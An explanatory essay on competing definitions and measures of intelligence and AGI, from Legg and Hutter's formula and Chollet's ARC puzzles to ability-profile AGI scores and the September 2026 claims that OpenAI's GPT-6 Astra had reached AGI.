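| Alternation is easy to describe | 5 and 2 | 0.9 × 1/32 + 0.1 × 1/4 ≈ 0.053 | 0.5 × 1/32 + 1.0 × 1/4 ≈ 0.266 |

Neither agent has changed its behavior, but agent B is now about five times as intelligent as agent A.

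### How much the reference machine matters

Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. They pointed out that changing the reference machine alters K by at most the length of a translator that lets one machine run programs written for the other. That difference hardly matters for a description a million bits long, but K is an exponent in their formula, so a difference of three bits multiplies or divides a weight by eight. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machines were simple.

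Hutter himself later co-wrote *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". The paper considered AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the test. In one possible environment, AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. On some reference machine, this environment is so easy to describe that it has 99% of the total weight. When that machine is used for the test, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while agents that start with a different action score at least 0.99.

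The same kind of trick can make almost any agent look highly intelligent. For example, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine gives most of the weight to an environment in which the agent loses all future rewards as soon as it does something.

Leike and Hutter proved that even a very intelligent agent can't beat a stupid one in every computable environment, because whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that behavior and punishes the alternative. Which agent scores higher therefore depends on how the environments are weighted.

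Leike and Hutter call the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. Their result doesn't show that switching between two ordinary programming languages would change whether a person ranks as more intelligent than a thermostat. Excluding the strange machines, though, requires a definition of a natural one, and a 2010 attempt to define one mathematically failed. Requiring that the machine be easy to translate to and from a normal one isn't enough, because for a margin of 1%, a rigged machine of the do-nothing kind needs at most seven extra bits to run the normal machine's programs. Leike and Hutter also point out that someone would still have to choose the normal machine.

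Under Legg and Hutter's formula, no human examiner decides that mathematics matters more than music, but someone still has to decide which environments count as simple. This is similar to choosing how to combine the test scores in the earlier example of a system that took five tests.

The formula also can't produce an actual score because K is uncomputable, meaning no program can find the shortest description of everything it is given. This didn't trouble Legg and Hutter, who were offering a definition, not a test. They compared it to randomness, which mathematicians can define precisely although no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence is random. A practical test could sample some environments and replace K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. José Hernández-Orallo had already built something similar, the C-Test, which consists of letter puzzles with calculated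 complexities. One of the easier puzzles is to continue the sequence a, d, g, j (the answer is m). He tried the test on people and got reasonable results, but it only requires them to spot patterns, not to act in an environment.

Legg and Hutter say it is hard to know how people would score on their formula. They suggest that humans might not do especially well compared with some learning programs, because so much of the brain is specialized for our own senses. Someone who accepts the formula would have to accept that result if it turned out to be true, while others would take it as a sign that the formula measures something other than intelligence.

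### Intelligence as learning from little

Chollet takes the second view. He thinks a human frame of reference is necessary and rejects the idea of a single absolute scale for all possible minds. People can only recognize and test intelligence within some range of tasks, and they have to choose that range according to what they value. For now, he argues, it should be the tasks that matter to humans.

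Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what to measure within that range. They measure how much reward an agent gets, which is a kind of performance. Chollet thinks performance is a poor guide because developers can raise it by building knowledge into a system or giving it enormous amounts of practice. His example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

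Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how well a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills. He gives a long formula for this, but for each task it comes down to

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

"Priors" are the useful information about the task that the system starts with, and "experience" is the useful new information it gains while learning. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how different the final task is from the practice, given what the system already had. If the simplest solution to the practice problems also solves the final ones, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit. Chollet then averages over the tasks, weighting each by how much we value it.

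Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. The faster learner needs experience of 0.3, so it scores 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1. The slower learner needs experience of 1.9, so it scores 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2. Both would get the same mark on a final exam, but by Chollet's measure the faster learner is five times as intelligent.

This gives Chollet a way to explain why critics seem to keep changing the standard for intelligence, which AI researchers often complain about. Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, such as playing good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. Chollet thinks the critics had a point, because the intelligence was in the researchers who worked out how to write the program. He compares the finished program to the ink and paper of a written proof.

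Chollet's definition is neat, but it sets a standard that is very hard to meet. Skill at a particular task never demonstrates intelligence, however difficult the task, unless the task consists of learning many new skills. The anonymous dialogue partner in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) likes the definition but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. We do call people intelligent for what they can already do, and in 1921 Henmon wanted to count knowledge as part of intelligence. Chollet's definition is closer to Woodrow's "capacity to acquire capacity".

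Chollet's formula has the same technical problems as universal intelligence. He measures priors, experience and difficulty by the length of the shortest program, so they are uncomputable and depend on a reference machine. In practice he relies on a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which consists of puzzles with colored grids. The test-taker sees a few examples of a transformation and has to apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as that objects persist, that some things have goals, and how to count small numbers. A later version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses unfamiliar interactive environments and measures efficiency by how many actions a system takes.

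Aguilera Briones warns that researchers who rely on these puzzles may end up measuring an aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence, which is Boring's problem again. Still, the puzzles have supported Chollet's claim that equal scores can hide large differences. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. But that comparison measures efficiency by cost, while Chollet's formula uses information. He discusses computing time and energy as possible additions to the definition but leaves them out.

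### Intelligence as coping with shortage

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". By this definition, an intelligent system doesn't know enough to be sure of the right answer and doesn't have time to work through every possibility, so it has to do its best with what it has and learn from the result. A program that sorts a list of names doesn't count as intelligent, because it already has a complete method and everything it needs to apply it.

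To choose between definitions, Wang borrows four requirements from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: a good working definition should be close to common usage, exact, useful for research, and simple. Wang admits that these requirements conflict and that researchers will weigh them differently, but he insists that a definition that didn't apply to an ordinary human would be about something other than intelligence. By these standards, universal intelligence is very exact but less close to common usage, since nobody knows whether it would rank people highly.

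Legg and Hutter had already rejected an earlier version of Wang's definition. They consider any mention of limited resources "either superfluous, or wrong". It is superfluous if every real system has limits, and wrong if someone could build a computer with practically unlimited power, because it would be odd to deny that such an impressive machine was intelligent. They add that if a rat could solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

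The rat example is a good objection to defining intelligence as results divided by resources, but Wang doesn't say that a system gets more intelligent as its resources shrink. The unlimited computer, which could find the best move in any game by trying everything, is a better test. Legg and Hutter would call it supremely intelligent because of what it achieves, but by Wang's definition it doesn't need intelligence. They disagree about whether "intelligence" should mean success or a way of managing when success isn't guaranteed, and no experiment on the computer would settle that.

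The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published several replies to Wang. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* accepts much of his account but suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, partly because we judge animals and human experts that way. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, calls Wang's argument thoughtful but notes that it favors his own research project, the reasoning system NARS. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang set out to mark the boundaries of AI as a field but defined only intelligence.

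Rapaport's objection is fair, and it matters for the argument about the name because even a perfect definition of intelligence wouldn't explain why, in Haigh's example, one route-finding algorithm counted as AI and a closely related one didn't. Wang partly concedes this when he says that, in the dictionary sense, AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing.

### One chess computer and one language model

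IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, rates very differently under different definitions of intelligence. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them, and Deep Blue clearly meets that definition. It would fail Turing's game because it can't hold a conversation. It scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, since chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. They rank it below a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have worked so far. Chollet would give it almost no credit, because its programmers supplied the skill.

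The more recent definitions also give different results for a large language model. Suppose its developers have finished training it and it can't change permanently afterwards. It can discuss almost any subject, so it has a good chance in Turing's game. It should also have far more universal intelligence than Deep Blue, because it can attempt many more tasks. Legg and Hutter don't subtract anything for the huge amount of text it learned from. They say they wouldn't care if an agent were a gigantic lookup table, as long as it worked.

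Chollet's measure discounts what a model gains from its training text. When the model answers a question much like thousands it has already seen, its priors are high and the generalization difficulty is close to zero, so a correct answer adds very little to its score. Working out the rules of an unfamiliar puzzle from a few examples can add more. Wang's definition is harder to apply. The model has limited knowledge and time, and it can adjust to new information within a conversation, but it loses what it learned when the conversation ends. It would fit his definition better if its developers let it keep notes or continue training, even if it answered today's questions no more accurately.

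Comparing the model with a six-year-old child is harder still. The model holds far more information and would outscore the child on most written tests, but the child may need far fewer examples to learn a new game and will still remember it next week. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that it may be impossible to rank some pairs of systems, and that even when we can rank two systems by intelligence, there may be no natural unit for measuring the difference. If so, we can list what the child and the model can each do and how quickly each learns, but there may be no further fact about which is more intelligent.

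## Scoring AI systems against human abilities

Researchers can compare a machine with people by listing human abilities and checking which ones the machine matches, rather than ranking them on a single scale. In October 2025, 33 researchers tried to settle the argument over AGI this way. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and how good it is at them. The group included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the claims companies make for them, so the definition appealed to people who disagree about much else.

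Hendrycks and colleagues' definition covers only mental abilities, not physical skills. It also leaves out economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

### The theory behind the score

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Researchers built it by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. For example, someone who can repeat a long string of digits is usually also good at repeating a list of words, so both tasks go under one ability.

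The theory has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture quickly or linking two unrelated things in memory. These fall into a much smaller number of broad abilities, such as reasoning. The broad abilities correlate with one another too, so the theory puts *g* at the top.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this the most empirically validated model of human intelligence. Since the late 1990s, the designers of almost all major clinical intelligence tests have followed it, explicitly or not. *AI Evaluation* (2014) had already pointed out that the broad abilities roughly match the subfields in an AI textbook, such as reasoning, learning and perception. It also noted that reasoning, unlike chess, isn't a specific task, so evaluators have to choose which tasks represent it.

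### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10% of an "AGI Score", in which 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
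| Mathematics | Work out the area of a rectangle inside a quarter-circle | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
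| Visual processing | Find the path to the center of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two spoken nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say "hello" immediately after reading an instruction | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A third of GPT-5's thirty-point gain came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all in this assessment. Both models scored zero on storing new memories and on the part of memory retrieval that tests for invented facts. In one of those questions, the examiner asks about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that there was no such campaign.

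Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than setting a fixed exam, and anyone can test a system by hand with the best material available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training a model on the questions, but it also lets different graders reach different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues accept. An early version of their own paper gave GPT-5 a score of 58%.

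### What later models would score

Scores for models newer than GPT-5 are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, although companies had released several generations of better models.

GPT-5 missed 43 points, which gives some idea of what a later model could gain. It lost ten on memory storage, seven on speed, six each on working memory, retrieval and vision, four on hearing, three on reasoning and one on knowledge.

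Some of the most impressive progress since then would barely change the total. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model gains nothing by solving harder problems. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a research-level set, but this would not raise its mathematics mark above GPT-5's. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) puts the best version of GPT-5 at about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of Chollet's grid puzzles, and *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 90.4% by July 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues count such puzzles as on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 could gain only three more points, while a reliable long-term memory would be worth ten.

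In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory if it had the right software around it, but he doubted it would reach 100%. That was an informed guess, and GPT-5.4 is now out of date. Someone would have to grade the newest systems to know how they score.

### Performance and generality

Google DeepMind's 2023 framework *Levels of AGI* rates AI systems separately on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* compares the scheme to the standard levels of automation for cars.

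In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. The general systems of 2024 were only "Emerging", the level below Competent. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, counted as a narrow Virtuoso system.

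This clearly improves on a single word, because a brilliant specialist and a mediocre all-rounder get different labels. Comparing AI systems with skilled adults also makes the test harder than it sounds. Todd defends the comparison by pointing out that employers don't hire people at random for most jobs.

The generality scale is cruder than the performance scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) relays Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's criticism that the scale only lets a system be "narrow" or "general". They propose five degrees of breadth instead. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, add that the framework doesn't settle which tasks should count. This matters because whether a system can do "most tasks" depends on how the evaluator divides up the list. A system that can do mathematics but can't compose music or manage a project passes one task out of three. If the evaluator splits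 mathematics into algebra, geometry, calculus and probability, the same system passes four out of six.

### A profile without a total

DeepMind researchers returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which lists ten faculties. The eight basic ones are perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

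Some researchers argue that existing attempts to score AI systems against human abilities, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. They propose giving the same tests, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. The questions would be private, and an outside party would check the results. For each cognitive faculty, the evaluators would report the percentage of people the system outperformed.

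Burnell and colleagues do not add these percentages into a total. They think a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. They would also want further scrutiny of a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties before concluding that it matched that generality.

So far this is a plan. The three systems they profile are hypothetical, and they found few good tests of attention, learning, metacognition or social cognition.

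Shane Legg co-wrote the paper and also worked on *Levels of AGI*. Both frameworks measure machines against people, unlike the formula for universal intelligence he wrote with Hutter.

### Half the abilities at 100%

Suppose 100% means human level, and a system scores 100% on five of ten abilities and 0% on the other five. Its average score is 50%, its lowest is 0% and its highest is 100%. Real systems can be nearly this uneven. GPT-5 averaged 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that an AI model won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got 50.1% right, against 90.1% for people.

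Fourati objects to averaging because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

score = (average of each ability's score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. For the uneven system, setting p to 0.5 means taking the square roots of the scores, which are 10 and 0, averaging them to get 5, and squaring that to get 25%. Fourati's final measure averages the results for every p between −1 and 1. It gives the uneven system about 12% and GPT-4 7%, and it lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%.

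| Rule | Who uses it | Result | Verdict on the uneven system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Hendrycks and colleagues | 50% | Halfway to AGI |
| Average that penalizes low scores | Fourati | About 12% | Far from AGI |
| Number of abilities that reach the mark | *Levels of AGI*, roughly | 5 of 10 | Just short of "most" |
| Weakest ability | Burnell and colleagues, to rule systems out | 0% | Lacks human generality |
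| Strongest ability | None of these frameworks | 100% | Excellent, but possibly narrow |

Hendrycks and colleagues average a system's scores across abilities and require 100% for AGI. A system can only average 100% if it scores 100% on every ability, so their rule is as strict as requiring 100% on the weakest ability. Averaging affects how close a failing system seems to be, but not which systems pass.

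Lowering the pass mark would let a system pass despite a serious weakness in one ability. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote the paper with Hendrycks, makes his forecasts about a score of 95% or more in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). A system could reach 95% while failing half the tests of memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall and 0% for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

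People can also draw opposite conclusions from the same scores. Khoja and Hiscott described AI as "already halfway to AGI" and said that mostly ordinary research and engineering remained. *Continual Learning* argues that the zero for memory storage makes it impossible to predict when AGI will arrive. An average score of half may leave more than half the time or effort still to go, because the missing half may contain the hardest problem.

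Fourati is right that a total can hide a serious weakness, but his measure is also flawed. A single zero would reduce many of his averages to zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. When p is 0, GPT-5 gets 16% only because of that number, and making it a thousand times smaller would have halved the score. He supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2. But the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles test one kind of reasoning, and a model can get much better at them while still being unable to remember anything the next day.

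### Notes and memory

The rule about outside help matters most for memory. Engineers can make up for a model's poor long-term memory by including a lot of text in each prompt or by letting the model search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest of the system.

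If evaluators exclude tools, they are testing something that nobody uses, but if they allow them, the result depends on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. Burnell and colleagues admit that crediting a system for its tools is like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. A history test would also stop measuring memory if the system could look up the answers. They say the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

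The choice can greatly change the result. If a notebook program raised GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 30%, its average would rise by only three points, but Fourati's score for p = 0 would rise from 16% to roughly 55%.

### Whether human tests fit machines

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups tasks by how people's scores on them vary together, and machines' scores may not follow the same pattern. Speed, for example, is a measurable ability in people, but in an AI system it depends partly on the hardware and the network. Burnell and colleagues therefore report it separately, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues give it 10% of the total score.

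The theory may also leave out abilities that machines need. Researchers found the broad abilities by studying differences between people, so they could have missed abilities that every healthy adult has to about the same degree. Todd suspects that even a score of 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some missing abilities are hard to test. But Hendrycks and colleagues also give marks for generating short videos, which most educated adults cannot do.

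The tests can still be useful. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) tested several models with the fourth edition of Wechsler's adult intelligence test and compared six generations of Google's Gemini on similar tasks. The models improved unevenly, and they did so well on factual knowledge that harder questions made little difference to their scores. An IQ score would mean little for such a model, but developers can use the pattern of results to look for weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to show how well a weakness in each faculty predicts failure at real work.

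The weights are harder to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favor breadth and admit that others would be reasonable. GPT-5 scored 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, literacy and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70, so an evaluator who cared mainly about school subjects would put it close to 100%. The weights within each ability are also a choice. Planning is worth one point, the same as keeping a beat or drawing circles quickly with a mouse. A system with a gap in any ability that counts toward the score can't reach 100% under any weights, but any claim that AI is "57% of the way" to AGI depends on the weights chosen.

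### Which humans?

People's abilities differ enormously, so "human level" is not a fixed standard. Fletcher and Khan point out that it could mean the best person at each task, a random person or an average. A reader of Todd's essay added that even one expert's performance depends on the tools and time allowed, since a mathematician can do far more with pencil and paper than without.

In *The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026), Majumdar makes the objection formal. He argues that "human-level intelligence" can't serve as a definition because nobody has specified which people, tasks or resources to compare. People aren't general in any formal sense either, since they are adapted to a narrow range of problems and fail at arithmetic that is trivial for a machine. He concludes that a system can only be AGI relative to a stated set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance and a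 resource budget, and that a claim of AGI without these is undefined rather than false.

Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI. Suppose a system must succeed on 95% of tasks to qualify, and it succeeds on exactly 95%. Replacing one task in a hundred with a kind it always fails would lower its success rate to about 94%, so it would no longer qualify. Any test with a pass mark has borderline cases like this, but a system with a success rate of 99% would still qualify after the same change.

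His main argument is a good objection to the bare phrase "human level", but not a reason to give up on measurement. Burnell and colleagues would supply nearly everything he asks for, since they specify the people and intend to specify the tasks and tools. Someone could still object to their choices, but both sides would know what they disagreed about.

Specifying which people to compare against doesn't guarantee a sensible standard, though. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median on any faculty has significant weaknesses. Half of all people are below the median on each faculty, so most people must be below it on at least one of the ten. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything they test, not merely someone with a degree. Their examples include the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's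 Guardian Council. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short, but the published scores don't include any people. A machine could therefore fail both tests and still have a better profile than most of its developers.

### Whether to aim for AGI at all

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that even a well-measured AGI would be a poor goal for the field. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. In one, researchers believe they agree on a goal because they use the same term for it. In another, which the paper calls "generality debt", researchers put off deciding what kind of generality they need and why. The paper recommends pursuing a variety of more specific goals and giving more disciplines and communities a say in choosing them.

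A published score helps with the first trap, because anyone can read the ten abilities and object to them, but it could make other traps worse. A company that wanted a higher AGI Score would have a reason to improve its model's reaction time even if no user needed that, and making the model cheaper or safer would not raise the score.

Defenders of a common goal can reply that specific goals are easy to reach by narrow means, as Deep Blue's programmers did with chess, and that demanding breadth discourages this. But researchers can pursue breadth without agreeing on what counts as AGI. For example, they can use a profile of a model's abilities to find that it doesn't retain information from earlier conversations, and then work on its memory.

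## The claims of September 2026 that AGI had arrived

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters about the model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived," according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Says GPT-6 Astra Brings AGI Closer*. Neither man defined AGI or named a test that would show whether he was right.

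### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman hedged. When people looked back on the arrival of AGI, he told reporters, "I think it might be about this model". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide for themselves. He had been vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". He thought OpenAI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" with one of them.

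Taken literally, that is a forecast about how people will use a word, and a survey could test it. Turing had called it absurd to settle the meaning of "think" by survey. Earlier in the same interview, Brockman praised Turing for replacing a vague question with an operational definition, but he didn't offer one for AGI, which he called "this blurry thing".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, but also said it was "sort of" here, or close. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he agreed with the description. But he thought the term mattered to OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

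Huang had an obvious reason to want people to believe him, because OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he promised more chips as he made the announcement, and that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day.

Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's claim. CoreWeave, which depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%, and an analyst attributed the rise to Astra's quality. One day of trading proves little, but if Huang hoped that using the word "AGI" would raise Nvidia's share price, there is no sign here that it did.

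Huang had been more specific on Lex Fridman's podcast in March, when he counted a system as AGI if it could create a company worth $1 billion. The analyst told Roytburg that Astra might be able to do this in theory, but that it remained hypothetical until somebody saw it happen.

### What people had tested on Astra

Neither man had supplied a test, so the AGI Society, a research organization with its own conference and journal, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It published the comparison on 10 September. The tests began with Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something that its designers can't explain from how they designed it. For both, the Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models.

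Most of Astra's results came from benchmarks that OpenAI chose to report. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, also gives scores for competing models, and the table below includes them.

| Test | Subject | Astra | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using computer software | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | 55.8% |
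| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests | 61.2 | 65.7 |

OpenAI changed several figures in the post after publishing it, including a competitor's FrontierMath score, so small gaps mean little. Even so, the last two rows count against the claim that AGI arrived with Astra in particular. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on both, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that Astra replaced, scored 60.9 on the combined index. If a broad test of this kind can detect AGI, then AGI either arrived before September or has not arrived yet.

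The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with another system's work. Within days of the claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proposed proof and that Astra had then formalized and verified it. This is evidence of what the two systems could do together, but Brockman and Huang's claim was about Astra.

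### Ten tasks and a bet

The AGI Society included a test by Gary Marcus, the critic who co-wrote the ten-ability definition with Hendrycks, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage drew it up on 30 December 2024 for a bet, at odds of ten to one, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. In shortened form, the tasks are:

1. follow a new film, laugh at the right moments and explain the plot
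2. do much the same for a new novel
3. write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts
4. learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert
7. write Pulitzer-caliber books
8. write Oscar-caliber screenplays
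9. make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
10. turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The AI must do tasks 7 to 9 with little or no human involvement. Marcus and Brundage proposed that success on at least eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI.

Roytburg presents the list as a practical version of the "well-educated adult" standard, but the list is ten months older than that definition and much harder to meet. Only the first six tasks are within the range of ordinary adults and experts. A system that passed all six would still need two of the last four. Even if it could formalize any proof, it would also have to write a prizewinning book or screenplay or make a Nobel-caliber discovery. Hardly any human could pass. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, Physics Forums member gleem makes a similar complaint and adds that nobody uses these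 tasks to measure human intelligence. A reader of the original bet thought tasks 7 to 9 verged on superintelligence.

On launch day Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof is progress toward the tenth, although formalizing one proof doesn't show that it can formalize arbitrary ones. The proposed proof is a good candidate for the ninth, if a mathematical result counts as a scientific discovery, but it came from the internal model. The best evidence on the fourth task comes from a set of games.

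### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the third version of Chollet's puzzle test, and ARC Prize, a foundation he helped start, runs it. The player gets a simple turn-based game on a grid, without instructions, and has to work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

ARC Prize gave the games to about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. Leaving out those who gave up makes the baseline harder to match. A model loses marks if it takes more actions than the baseline, so it can't get full marks through prolonged trial and error.

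Earlier in 2026 the best models could barely play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize then tested Astra with two harnesses and several settings for how much it should reason:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
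| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ mostly in memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July that the standard harness discarded an earlier model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. The provider adapter keeps the reasoning from one request to the next and summarizes a long record instead of cutting off the beginning.

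The two widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. The adapter added 36 points at maximum effort and more than 61 with reasoning set to "none". With that second setting, there should have been little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from how it handled the record of the game.

### What counts as Astra

Even if everyone had agreed beforehand to call a system AGI if it scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3, they could still have disagreed about whether Astra qualified. Astra would have passed at every effort setting with the adapter and failed at every setting without it, and that definition doesn't specify whether the adapter counts as part of the system.

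OpenAI has a good argument for including the adapter. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, and it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. The human players also remembered what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. But ChatGPT subscribers buy the assembled system, and developers who connect to the model directly can turn the settings on.

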